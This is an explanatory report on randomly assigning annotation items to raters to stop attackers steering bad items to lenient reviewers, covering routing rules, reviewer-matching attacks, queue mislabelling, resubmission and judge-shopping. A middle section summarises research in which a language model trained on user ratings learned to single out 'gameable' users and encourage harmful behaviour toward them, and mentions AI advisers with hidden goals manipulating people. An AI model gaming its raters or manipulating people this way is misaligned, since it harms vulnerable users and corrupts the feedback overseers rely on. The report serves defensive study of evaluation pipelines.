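# Randomised and audited assignment of annotation items to raters as a defence against targeting lenient reviewers

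## How items reach raters, and why raters differ in strictness

Data annotation is the work of attaching human judgements to material so that a machine-learning system can learn from them or its developers can test it against them. For a language model, the material is mostly text that a model has produced. A person might mark an answer safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. An *item* is one piece of material, such as a model answer, a pair of answers, an image or a social-media post, and a *rater* is a person who judges items. Large projects use hundreds or thousands of raters, and some of them are lenient, meaning that they pass material most of their colleagues would reject. An *attacker* is anyone who wants a bad item approved or a false label recorded, and has much to gain if a lenient rater judges the item. The attacker may be the person who submitted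 the item, a rater working with that person, or a model whose training rewards approval. Randomised and audited assignment is a defence against steering items to lenient raters.

### One item's path

When a contractor submits a dialogue for teaching a model how to answer medical questions, the platform first works out who may judge it. Raters must read the language, and they may need a professional qualification or clearance to see confidential material. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a project on evaluating AI systems that operate a computer, had its vendor recruit annotators with at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of the same kind of work. It then sent each task to a technical or a non-technical pool, depending on the applications and skills involved. *Minority Reports* (2025), a paper on balancing the cost and quality of labels, describes a further step in which annotators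 practise on trial tasks to learn the guidelines. Filters like these improve the labels, but they also reduce the number of people who could receive the item, sometimes to a handful, which makes it easier to guess who will rate it.

The item then waits in a queue until a rater opens it. The rater's task varies a lot. In the human evaluation for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training for language models, reviewers scored each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) and ranked the responses for helpfulness and balance. Some judgements take far longer. A single *OSWorld-Pro* task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

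Many pipelines collect several judgements per item and combine them. *Minority Reports* describes a workflow in which several workers answer the same question and the platform takes the majority vote. Other teams have a second person check the first person's work. *OSWorld-Pro* paired each annotator with an experienced reviewer, though the reviewers found it hard to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) proposes a statistical model that merges scarce expert labels with cheaper crowd labels.

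Combining several raters' judgements reduces the effect of a lenient rater but does not remove it. Suppose a bad item judged by one rater has a 10% chance of passing if the rater is ordinary and a 60% chance if the rater is lenient. If three raters judge the item independently and the majority decides, its chance of passing is about 3% with no lenient raters, 12% with one, and 41% with two.

Developers then use the combined label to train or evaluate a model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chat models. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model to score highly with the reward model. A false label in this sequence affects more than the item it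 describes, because the reward model generalises from it. In evaluation, a false label changes a test score and may also change a decision about whether to release a model.

### Routing rules

*Routing* is the rule that determines which rater gets which item. Platforms differ mainly in how much of that choice they leave to the people involved.

The most permissive systems let raters choose their own work. Datasaur's *Looking to Improve Task Distribution?* (2025) advertises a feature that lets labelers assign themselves to new projects as they become available. *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (2025) used a "task-grabbing" scheme in which annotators who had finished one batch could claim another, which kept work moving and stopped any one person from taking on too much. Self-selection suits managers who do not know who is free. However, a rater who knows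 which project or batch holds a particular item can try to claim it, and a submitter with a friend in the pool can simply tell them what to look for. Raters who choose whole batches have less control over which items they get than those who choose single items, but they still have some.

Under a second rule, the next item goes to the first rater who is free. This is the default in the labelling tool Diffgram. According to Diffgram's *User Task Management*, a task goes to whoever asks for the next one, and the software then locks everyone else out of it. No one openly picks a partner, but the submitter often chooses when to submit and the rater always chooses when to ask, so both can influence the pairing through timing. Encord, another labelling platform, orders tasks by priority and then by age, oldest first, so anyone who can view the queue can predict the next item fairly easily.

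Skipping loosens the rule further, because a rater can refuse items until the wanted one turns up. In the open-source version of Label Studio, a task that one annotator skips leaves that annotator's queue and appears to another. Raters should still be able to decline material that is distressing or outside their competence. HumanSignal's *How to Configure Task Assignment Settings for Optimal Workflow*, a guide to the commercial version, recommends automatic distribution over manual and describes skipping as a setting for the project's manager to configure.

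Where expertise matters, platforms often compute a *match score*, which measures how well a rater's skills fit an item, and give the item to the rater with the best score. (Papers on conference peer review call this number "similarity".) *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system whose scheduling program weighs each annotator's expertise, cost and record of consistency against the task's difficulty and the budget. Best-match routing probably gives the best labels when everyone is honest. Its weakness is that the same inputs lead to the same rater. The submitter controls the item's wording and the rater often writes the profile, so both supply inputs to the score.

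Lastly, an organisation may keep a fixed team for each client or topic, or let a manager assign tasks to named people, as Diffgram and Encord allow. Fixed teams build up knowledge of the client's rules, but a submitter who chooses the topic label also chooses the team, and after some months may recognise its members by their habits.

*Minority Reports* presents random assignment as the ordinary way of matching tasks to annotators. A list shuffled in advance and left in a shared folder is random enough to spread the work evenly, or to stop one rater's habits from skewing the labels for one kind of item. To defend against an attacker, the draw must also be unpredictable, and someone must be able to confirm afterwards that it took place as described.

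### What leniency is

A *lenient rater* passes bad items markedly more often than the rest of the pool, whether from habit, carelessness or a bribe. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that rater *j* passes an item, given that the item is bad. Rater *j* is lenient if *p*ⱼ is well above the pool's average. The definition is limited to bad items because a raw approval rate also depends on the quality of the items a rater receives. A rater who approves 95% of everything may be lenient or may just have received good items.

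*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) simulates raters who differ in strictness. Each simulated rater has a cut-off between the 50th and 90th percentile of severity, passes every item below it and flags the rest. A rater with a cut-off at the 60th percentile therefore always flags an item at the 70th, while a rater with a cut-off at the 80th always passes it. Real raters are less consistent, but an attacker can use the stable part of their behaviour.

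Random error differs from leniency because it can go in either direction. A tired rater may pass a bad item today and reject a good one tomorrow, and might give the opposite verdict on seeing the same item again. If all raters make such errors equally often, an attacker has no reason to prefer one of them. But a rater who clicks at random passes half of all bad items, which for an attacker's purposes is leniency, whatever the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency was systematic and biased in direction in two collections of human feedback. When they removed the highly inconsistent annotators, mean harm ratings shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Statistical models can estimate each rater's strictness separately from the difficulty of the items, and *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI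 Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies one family of these models to AI evaluation.

Disagreement about values is harder to separate out. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, argue that disagreement over controversial politics or edgy humour shows how people see harm and should not be averaged away as noise. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, go further and build a content filter that learns each user's tolerance for violence, insult and several other kinds of harm. On that view, a tolerant rater has made no error. Some disagreement comes from the question itself. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of generated images, found that ratings change depending on whether people consider harm to themselves or to others, which annotation tasks tend to leave unspecified.

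Leniency has a firm meaning only relative to a written standard. A rater who keeps passing items that a guideline plainly forbids is lenient, but one who passes items the guideline doesn't cover may just hold a minority view. This distinction hardly matters for the random draw, since an honest, tolerant rater whose verdict an attacker can predict is as useful a target as a careless one. It matters a great deal when the organisation checks verdicts, because a crude check would punish honest dissent along with carelessness and bribery.

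### How far raters differ on safety

The largest recent measurement of rater agreement on images is *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 637 crowd raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model made from it. Each rater saw about 50 pairs, assigned at random within each demographic group, and scored harm on a five-point scale. Across 31,980 responses, agreement between raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

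Mishra and colleagues analysed the same data alongside the verdicts of trained raters, who followed detailed guidelines and answered only "safe" or "unsafe". Five trained raters judged each pair, and on average 4.09 of them agreed. Five people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 3.44, so 4.09 is somewhat below the midpoint between coin-tossing and unanimity. Raters evidently still differ after training and with detailed guidelines.

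Demographic background explains little of the spread. Agreement within groups that shared both gender and ethnicity ranged from 0.21 among East Asian men to 0.29 among White women, close to the figure for the whole pool. Rastogi and colleagues did find systematic differences in how raters scored harm to themselves. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. These differences are statistically reliable but small, since both probabilities are close to an even chance.

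Mishra and colleagues mainly studied whether a group's scores rise steadily as the violation gets worse. Measured against the trained raters' verdicts, the scores of Latinx and East Asian groups tracked small differences in severity least closely, but those groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. This is a difference in how people use a scale, and it does not necessarily make anyone lenient. The analysis compares groups and does not give each rater's pass rate on bad items, *p*ⱼ, which an attacker would want to know.

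*PluriHarms* allows a more direct comparison of individual raters, because all 100 participants judged all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. Since everyone saw the same items, a difference between two raters' averages cannot come from which items they received. Li and colleagues found that the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm scores, or about 7% once the analysis allowed the traits to interact, against 27% for features of the prompts. They point out that the design leaves most of the variation to the prompts, so the small share for traits is partly an artefact. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could infer little about a rater's strictness from age, education and politics alone, and would do better with a record of the rater's past verdicts.

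Both datasets probably overstate how much raters differ in everyday work. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier judges had split, taking the most evenly divided first, and Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range. Most raters would presumably agree on a plain request for help with a violent crime. The choice of rater matters most for borderline items, and a competent attacker will tend to submit those.

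Replacing human raters with language models would change how strict ratings are overall, as well as reduce the differences in strictness between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026, *Rating the Raters*) compared nine models with the human raters of a hate-speech dataset (50,070 comments, 11,143 annotators) and found that all nine flagged content more readily than the median human rater.

### The defence in outline

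The defence makes it hard to predict which rater will get an item, then checks both the draw and the verdicts. For each item, the platform lists the eligible raters and gives each one an *assignment probability*, the chance that the item goes to that person. It may set a *cap* on this probability so that even a rater who is by far the best match is not close to certain to get the item. It then draws a rater at random and keeps a *draw log* of the eligible raters, their probabilities, the software's random seed and the rater chosen. To check the verdicts, the organisation hides *gold items*, whose correct label it already knows, among the ordinary work, and sends some finished items for *re-rating* by a second person who does not know the first verdict. Few studies have tested this combination directly in annotation pipelines, and most of the numbers come from conference peer review, where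 organisers assign papers to expert referees (*peer reviewers*) and researchers have studied the same problem for longer. The mathematics of a random draw is the same in both settings, but figures on behaviour should be applied to raters with more care, because a peer reviewer handles a few papers over several weeks and a rater may get through hundreds of items in that time.

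## How an attacker reaches a lenient rater

An attacker needs at least a vague idea of who is lenient and some influence over the routing. A submitter may know one rater personally, or may have noticed that items sent on Sunday nights tend to be approved. The submitter can influence the routing through the item's text, labels or time of arrival. Researchers have closely measured one kind of influence in conference peer review, where an author writes a paper so that the matching software picks the reviewer the author wants.

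### Shaping the item

Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, tested how far an author can exploit best-match routing without the reviewer's help. They simulated the assignment of papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using its real committee of 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers. The matching software described each paper and each reviewer's past publications as a mixture of topics, then sent each paper to the five reviewers with the highest match scores. A search program then altered a paper step by step until a chosen reviewer entered the top five or an unwanted one dropped out.

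With full access to the matching system, the attack by Eisenhofer and colleagues worked in 99.7% of trials. It typically took about 700 word changes to get a chosen reviewer assigned and about 1,000 to remove one, in papers averaging 7,649 words. Readers could not see these changes because they were in the document file but not on the printed page. When the researchers allowed only changes to the visible text, and few enough to stay inconspicuous, success fell to about 41%. Software that reads the page as an image defeated every invisible change but had no effect on the visible ones.

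Few attackers would have full access, so the team also tested one who knew only the names on the committee. This attacker collected the reviewers' papers from public sources, trained imitation matching systems on them, and altered the submission until the attack worked on every imitation. Success rates reached 90% for getting a chosen reviewer assigned and 81% for keeping one off the paper. They changed little when the attacker's collection of papers differed from the conference's, so keeping the matching data secret offers little protection when anyone can reconstruct the reviewers' profiles. But making the attack work on eight imitations took a median of 7,556 word changes, about as many words as a whole paper contains. The high success rates therefore depend on invisible edits, and a platform that receives plain text, or reads documents as images, should expect much lower ones.

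Eisenhofer and colleagues started with reviewers who were already good matches, ranked sixth to tenth for the paper. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) tested reviewers who ranked much lower, in a far larger pool, and had the reviewer collude with the author. It used 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The matching software there was a neural network that compares a submission's title and abstract with the reviewer's past papers. The reviewer cut the publication list in their profile down to the one paper closest to the submission, and the author edited the abstract to resemble that paper.

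In 300 automated trials, 93% of reviewers who started in 101st place for a paper finished in the top five. The platform normally sets the match score to zero below 100th place, so these reviewers would otherwise have had almost no chance of getting the paper. The rate was 92% in 25 further trials in which a person checked that the edited abstracts still made sense. Even from 1,001st place, where the author and reviewer may work on quite different subjects, 67% reached the top five.

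Each half of the attack also worked alone, though less well. Trimming the profile without editing the abstract moved 41% of reviewers from 101st place into the top five. Editing the abstract without trimming the profile moved 32% when the software averaged over the reviewer's papers and 49% when it used only the closest one. The figures for editing alone are more relevant to a lenient but honest rater, who will not trim a profile to help an attacker. Longer profiles help the defence. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that only 19% reached the top five when reviewers had to keep ten papers.

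Readers rarely recognise these edits as an attack. Hsieh and colleagues had 58 researchers write short reviews of papers whose abstracts a language model had either manipulated or only paraphrased. The reviewers called the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24% of the manipulated cases and 6% of the paraphrased ones. None of them suspected bad intent, though no one had told them to look for it. Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 21 readers directly whether a program had manipulated the paper. The readers flagged two of the nine untouched papers and one of the 12 manipulated ones. They flagged the manipulated paper for faults that the attack had not introduced.

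Both teams measured match scores and ranks. Real assignments also depend on reviewers' limited time and any conflicts of interest. Eisenhofer and colleagues partly tested the effect of these constraints by simulating up to 1,000 competing submissions, and found that the attack's success declined only slightly.

The numbers could be higher or lower in annotation. A 200-word model answer leaves less room for padding, because it has no abstract or bibliography where extra words can go and the rater reads all of it. But a rater's profile may be a short list of self-declared skills, which is easier to tailor than a publication record. The attacker also doesn't need to know how strict any rater is in general. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that an author working alone can steer a paper to a reviewer who is unfamiliar with the subject and likely to miss its faults. Removing the one rater who would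 certainly notice the faults may work just as well.

If the platform draws uniformly from everyone eligible, an attacker gains nothing by shaping an item to raise its match score with a lenient rater. If the platform weights the draw by match score, shaping still helps, but only up to whatever cap the platform sets. Hsieh and colleagues recommend some randomness because they regard no part of automated matching as entirely safe from manipulation.

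### Mislabelling the item

Platforms usually sort items into queues by language, topic and priority before they assign raters, whether by matching or at random, and may rely on the submitter for those labels. An attacker who knows that one queue has few or careless raters can label an item so that it goes to that queue.

*Queue Manipulation*, from the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF), lists several versions of this trick. AATMF is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and *About · the framework & the group* (Aizen and Shemesh, 2026) presents it as the work of a small independent research group. Its entries on human review describe mechanisms and countermeasures but give no measured success rates, so they are best used as a checklist. In one version, false metadata sends the item to a team that isn't qualified to judge it. In another, the attacker tunes the item to qualify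 for a fast track with lighter checks. An item can also pass without any rater seeing it, because a low priority label can leave it unread until a timer approves it automatically, and a flood of submissions can trigger the same automatic approval.

Queues with few raters are hard to avoid for less widely used languages. AATMF's *Cultural & Language Arbitrage* says that moderation platforms tend to have many trained reviewers for widely used languages and far fewer for the rest, where they may fall back on machine translation or on reviewers who don't know the culture. An attacker can then write in dialect or slang, or mix two languages, so that the reviewer misses the harmful meaning. This makes the reviewer lenient on those items, even if they are strict on others.

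A random draw only partly helps, because it happens after items are sorted into queues. Suppose the main pool has 200 raters, 10 of them lenient, so a uniform draw sends an item to a lenient rater 5% of the time. If a false label moves the item to a queue of four raters, one of whom is lenient, a uniform draw from that queue picks the lenient rater 25% of the time. With the pass rates used earlier (10% for an ordinary rater, 60% for a lenient one), the chance that a bad item gets through rises from 12.5% to 22.5%.

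The remedy is for the platform, not the submitter, to set the labels. The platform can detect an item's language itself, and AATMF recommends computing priority and routing on the platform's own servers, where submitters can't see the rules. It also recommends comparing items with the teams they reached, and flagging any whose metadata changed shortly before submission. These measures don't add raters to a small queue. If only four qualified people read a language, an attacker who writes in it can label the item truthfully and still face only those four raters. For such queues the organisation has to rely more on checking the verdicts.

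### Choosing when to submit

If each item goes to the next free rater, a submitter who knows that a lenient rater works nights can submit at night to reach that rater. If raters take the oldest items first, the submitter must also estimate the backlog, which is easier at quiet hours. A submitter without inside knowledge can still learn from experience which hours bring approvals.

Randomisation may leave this route open, depending on which raters are in the draw. Suppose five raters in a workforce of 100 are lenient, and two of those five are on a night shift of eight. If the platform draws only from people at work when an item arrives, an item submitted at night has a 25% chance of reaching a lenient rater, against 5% for a draw from the whole workforce. The platform could instead collect items over a day or so and assign them together, drawing from everyone due to work in the coming period.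 The attacker then can't use submission time to predict who will rate an item, but every item has to wait. Conferences already do this, with one deadline and one large assignment, which is probably why there is little about timing in the peer-review research.

AATMF's *Timing Attack Exploitation* covers moments when a review system's checks are missing or weak, such as maintenance windows, grace periods after a policy change, and errors at time-zone boundaries. An item that arrives at such a moment may pass even if every rater is alert and strict, so random assignment does not address the problem. AATMF mainly advises holding high-risk items until the checks are working again.

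### A rater who claims the item

When raters choose their own work, a colluding rater needs only a title or odd phrase agreed with the submitter to recognise the item and claim it first.

The equivalent in peer review is bidding, in which reviewers say which submissions they would like to review. Hsieh and colleagues describe bidding as easy to manipulate. They report that two large venues, the computer-vision conference CVPR and the language-technology service ACL Rolling Review, have abolished it for that reason. Their experiment assumed no bidding, so abolishing it still leaves the matching software open to attack.

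A random draw stops a rater from claiming an item, as long as the rater can't return unwanted items and keep asking for new ones. If the platform makes a fresh random draw each time someone skips, repeated skipping helps much less, because the skipping rater is no more likely than anyone else to get the item they want.

Skipping can still favour lenient raters without any collusion. Careful raters may be more likely to decline an item that is long, confusing or unpleasant, while someone who clicks through everything declines nothing. Suppose 5% of a large pool is lenient and never skips, and the other raters each skip a particular item half the time. If the platform redraws until someone accepts, the chance that a lenient rater ends up judging the item is

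0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%,

nearly double the share of lenient raters in the pool. An attacker can encourage this by writing items that conscientious people would rather not judge. Platforms can log every skip and look for items that several people passed over before someone approved them.

An attacker who controls some of the raters doesn't need to steer items at all. In AATMF, *Feedback Loop Manipulation* includes recruiting lenient or bribed raters and coordinating groups of fake accounts, and *Annotation Quality Attacks* describes annotators who deliberately corrupt labels so that a model learns the attacker's chosen mistakes. Even a fair random draw will send about a tenth of the items to someone who controls a tenth of the accounts, so deals between raters and submitters need separate defences.

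### Trying again after a rejection

A submitter whose item fails can change a few words and send it again. The submitter needs to know only that the item failed, and nothing about the raters or the routing rule. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention resubmission as a way to improve the odds of their attack, since an author can resubmit a rejected paper and repeat the manipulation.

Random assignment can make it easier to reach a lenient rater by resubmitting a rejected item. Under best-match routing, a lightly edited item will probably return to the rater who rejected it, and that rater may remember it. Under random assignment, it will probably go to someone new, so each attempt is another chance of reaching a lenient rater. The months between deadlines partly protect conferences from this tactic. An annotation platform may accept a new version within minutes, so the tactic takes much less time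 there.

The platform therefore needs a rule for resubmissions as well as random assignment. It can search for near-duplicates and attach the earlier rejection to the new version, or require a second opinion before an approval overturns a rejection. A submitter can reword an item until no duplicate search will find it, so a limit on attempts per submitter is useful when the search fails.

A model in training does something similar on a larger scale, without planning to. It produces thousands of answers to similar prompts, and training makes the kinds that raters approve more common. If lenient raters approve a certain kind of bad answer, the model will tend to produce more of it.

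### A model that learns whom to exploit

If the model also has information about who will judge it, training can teach it to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety. The model talked with the simulated users, and a second language model scored its replies as the user would. Training then favoured replies like the best-rated ones and discouraged replies like the worst. The team repeated the whole process until the ratings stopped rising.

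In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling, drug use or violent impulses. Some users, called "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest rated such replies badly. The model learned to encourage the gameable users and to give everyone else proper advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

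On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, so its harmful behaviour was hard to see in aggregate scores. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce that behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model steered users away from booking at all.

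The cues that identified gameable users started out obvious. The model saw notes from earlier sessions, which described some users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Williams and colleagues then replaced these notes with weaker cues, using a population in which half the users were gameable:

- **Tone of the first message.** With the notes gone but the tone still telling, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the tone was hard to read, it struggled to tell users apart from a single message but had no trouble after two turns of conversation.
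- **Conversation alone.** When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out the user's type from later replies. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- **Favourite colour.** The notes returned, but the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this arbitrary signal faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility.

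The colour result is the most awkward for anyone running an annotation project, because it means that removing names and obviously revealing details is not enough. Any stable feature in the model's input that correlates with leniency could be used to identify lenient raters. That feature might be a rater's dialect or a habit of writing prompts in lower case.

The cues matter because they let a model give harmful answers only to gameable raters. Let λ be the share of gameable raters, and suppose a harmful answer gains *g* points of reward with a gameable rater and loses *l* points with any other rater. A model that can't tell them apart gains from harmful answers on average only if λ*g* is greater than (1 − λ)*l*. At λ = 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. A model that can tell them apart gains whenever *g* is positive, however small λ is. Williams and colleagues similarly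 suggest that an uncertain model's behaviour will depend on how common gameable users are.

Paid annotators are probably harder to target than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one rater's weaknesses. The exception is projects where annotators chat with the model themselves, because each message reveals something about them.

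Random routing has no effect when the rater talks to the model live, because the model writes its answers after the draw and can adapt to the person it got. Hiding the rater's identity is not enough by itself either. If one fixed team judges all the medical questions and happens to be lenient, the model can use the topic of the prompt to predict a lenient rater. A project therefore needs to ensure both that nothing in the item predicts the rater and that no information about the rater reaches the model before it answers. Where people must chat with the model, a practical compromise is to have a different, randomly drawn rater judge the finished transcript, since the cues in the conversation then describe someone whose verdict doesn't count.

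Keeping secret which rater approved an item matters against human attackers too. If a platform shares this with submitters, even under a pseudonym, they can gradually build a record of what each rater approves. They then know which queue or night shift to target.

The 2024 experiment used simulated users and a main model that was small by current standards, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. They found that the same kind of training also increased harmful behaviour in a different family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not repeat the 2% experiment on those models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulation by AI assistants, summarises two studies of real people from the same year. Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective, and the odds that participants chose the inferior option rose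 five- to eightfold, although the participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. The first result suggests that approval ratings can miss manipulation of real people. Neither study shows that training on paid raters' verdicts teaches a model to single out the lenient ones, and the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

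### What random assignment does to each route

The table assumes that the platform draws uniformly from the eligible raters and makes a new draw for every submission.

| Route | Routing rule that makes it work | Effect of a random draw | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the item's text, or the rater's profile | Best match | Blocks | Returns in part if the draw favours high match scores |
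| Mislabelling topic, language or priority | Any rule that sorts items into queues first | Weakens | The attacker can choose the queue, though not the rater |
| Submitting when a lenient rater is on shift | First free rater | Blocks if the draw covers the whole workforce, weakens if it covers only those at work | Small night or weekend shifts |
| Exploiting timers, overflow rules or maintenance gaps | Automatic approval without a rater | Leaves untouched | The whole attack |
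| A rater claiming the item | Self-selection | Blocks | Skipping can still move items towards lenient raters |
| Resubmitting after rejection | Any rule that treats the new version as a new item | Leaves untouched, and may help the attacker | Each attempt is a new chance |
| A model predicting its rater from the prompt | Fixed teams or best match | Blocks | Tricks that work on most raters |
| A model reading its rater during a live chat | Any rule, if the chat partner also gives the verdict | Leaves untouched | The whole attack, unless someone else judges the transcript |

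## Uniform random assignment and what it guarantees

The simplest version of the defence gives every eligible rater the same chance of getting each item. A conference can assign all its papers in one batch after a deadline, but most annotation platforms have to assign items one at a time as they arrive. Courts have to assign lawsuits the same way. According to Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, every federal court in the United States assigns cases at random as its baseline rule, with limited departures. Some litigants have tried hard to avoid random assignment, and their methods would also work on an annotation queue.

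### The draw, step by step

When an item arrives, the platform saves a fixed copy so that nobody can change the text once a rater has it. It identifies the language and topic itself, then lists the raters who are qualified, have no connection with the submitter and have room for more work. The software picks a whole number from 1 to *N*, the number of raters on the list, with equal probability, and sends the item to the rater in that position. The platform logs the draw before it shows anyone the item. Otherwise an operator could repeat the draw until a convenient name came up and record only the last attempt.

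The rater sees the item without the submitter's name, account or client, and the submitter learns the verdict but nothing about who gave it. Links and embedded images can also reveal identities. ACL Rolling Review, which keeps authors and peer reviewers anonymous to each other, bans links to file-hosting services that can track downloads, since such a service may show the author who opened the file. An annotation item that loads an image from the submitter's own server creates a similar risk, because the server records when someone opened the image and from which internet address. The platform should therefore copy images and linked pages to its own storage.

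With *p*ⱼ again standing for the chance that rater *j* passes a bad item, a single uniform draw lets the item through with probability

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*,

which is just the average over the eligible raters. An attacker can still raise the individual *p*ⱼ by disguising the item better. But nothing in the item's wording changes how much each rater counts in the average. (If the platform weights the draw by expertise, the wording matters again to some extent.)

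In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 10 lenient raters pass a bad item 60% of the time and the other 90 pass it 5% of the time. An attacker who can steer the item to a lenient rater succeeds 60% of the time. Under a uniform draw, the attacker succeeds 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% of the time, even if they know which raters are lenient. This large drop is more of an obstacle for an attacker who needs one particular item approved than for one who would accept any approval, since about ten of 100 different bad items would still pass.

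### Drawing within a language or topic

Few raters can judge every item, so platforms usually draw raters at random within *strata*, groups of items that share a language or topic, each with its own list of qualified raters. The guarantee then holds separately in each stratum, so a small stratum with several lenient raters remains a weak point even if the draw is fair.

Some American courts have had strata with a single judge. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023) explains that the courthouse where a litigant files can determine the judge, because only one judge routinely takes the cases filed there. The law firm Troutman (2023) reports that when the Western District of Texas began drawing judges for patent cases from the whole district, the share going to the judge many patent owners had sought out fell. Specialist panels can also concentrate cases. LSTA, a trade association, reports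 that one Texas judge handled 39% of the large bankruptcy cases it discusses, and that a Texas court has refused to give up its separate panel for complex cases.

A platform should draw raters from the widest group that can judge the item competently, and split off a stratum only where a particular skill matters. It can also set a minimum size for each stratum and, when one falls below it, ask for more than one verdict on each item or check a larger share of the verdicts afterwards.

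### Why raters must not skip freely

Letting raters skip items freely undermines even a fair draw, because strict raters may skip more items than lenient ones. In the 100-rater pool, suppose only the strict raters skip an unpleasant item, and they do so half the time. The item's chance of passing then rises from 10.5% to 15%.

A colluding rater can also raise their chance of getting a friend's item by staying available. Suppose the platform draws only from raters who are free, about 20 of the 100 at any moment. A rater who returns every unwanted item within seconds is free for almost every draw, and so has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting the friend's item, compared with about 1 in 100 for a rater who does the work and is free about a fifth of the time.

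Raters still need a way to decline. The platform can ask about distressing topics and conflicts of interest in advance and leave affected raters off the list, which does no harm because they haven't seen the item. After the draw, it can accept a few stated reasons, log each refusal, and treat the rater as busy for about as long as the item would have taken. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* follow a similar principle. The organisers replace a reviewer who reports an emergency or a newly discovered conflict. If a reviewer merely seems unreliable, the organisers add another reviewer but keep the original assignment, because unfinished reviews help them identify unreliable people.

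### Three raters instead of one

At roughly three times the cost, the platform can draw three raters for each item and go with the majority. If each draw is independent, a bad item in the example gets through with probability

3 × 0.105² × 0.895 + 0.105³ ≈ 3%.

About 27% of items now reach at least one lenient rater, up from 10%. A panel of one lenient rater and two strict ones passes only about 6% of bad items, so this increase matters less than it seems.

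Without the random draw, majority voting gives no protection. An attacker who can steer the item to three lenient raters succeeds 65% of the time, slightly more often than with one. If the attacker controls only one of the three places and the platform draws the other two raters at random, the item passes 12% of the time, which is still more often than if one randomly drawn rater decided alone. A platform that draws two raters at random but lets a manager or a matching program choose the third therefore wastes most of the money it spends on them.

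### Trying again until someone says yes

The scheme's largest weakness is resubmission. Lawyers have exploited it in the courts, where it is called judge-shopping. *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a lawyer who dropped a lawsuit and filed an identical complaint in the hope of drawing a different judge. The new judge noticed the overlap and found the conduct sanctionable. *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned* (2026), on the same blog, reports that a firm kept naming the same defendants, or a subgroup of them, in new cases until it drew a judge it liked. The tactic is decades old. *Vaqueria Tres Monjitas, Inc. v. Rivera Cubano* (2004), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico, recounts a similar accusation from 1985, which the lawyer concerned denied.

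If each submission goes to one newly drawn rater, the chance of at least one approval in *n* tries is 1 − 0.895ⁿ, which is 43% after five tries and 67% after ten. By the ninth try, the attacker is more likely to have won an approval than someone who could send the item directly to a lenient rater once. If three raters are drawn each time, the chance still rises with each try, but more slowly.

The table gives the chance that the bad item has got through after a given number of tries, under several rules for handling resubmissions.

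| Rule | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw of one rater | 10.5% | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Fresh draw of three raters, majority decides | 3% | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| Back to the first rater, who has forgotten the item | 10.5% | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| Back to the first rater, who repeats the old verdict | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| One new rater each time, and approvals must outnumber all rejections so far | 10.5% | 10.5% | 12% | 12% |

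The last three rows apply only if the platform recognises the item when it comes back. Otherwise, the first row applies.

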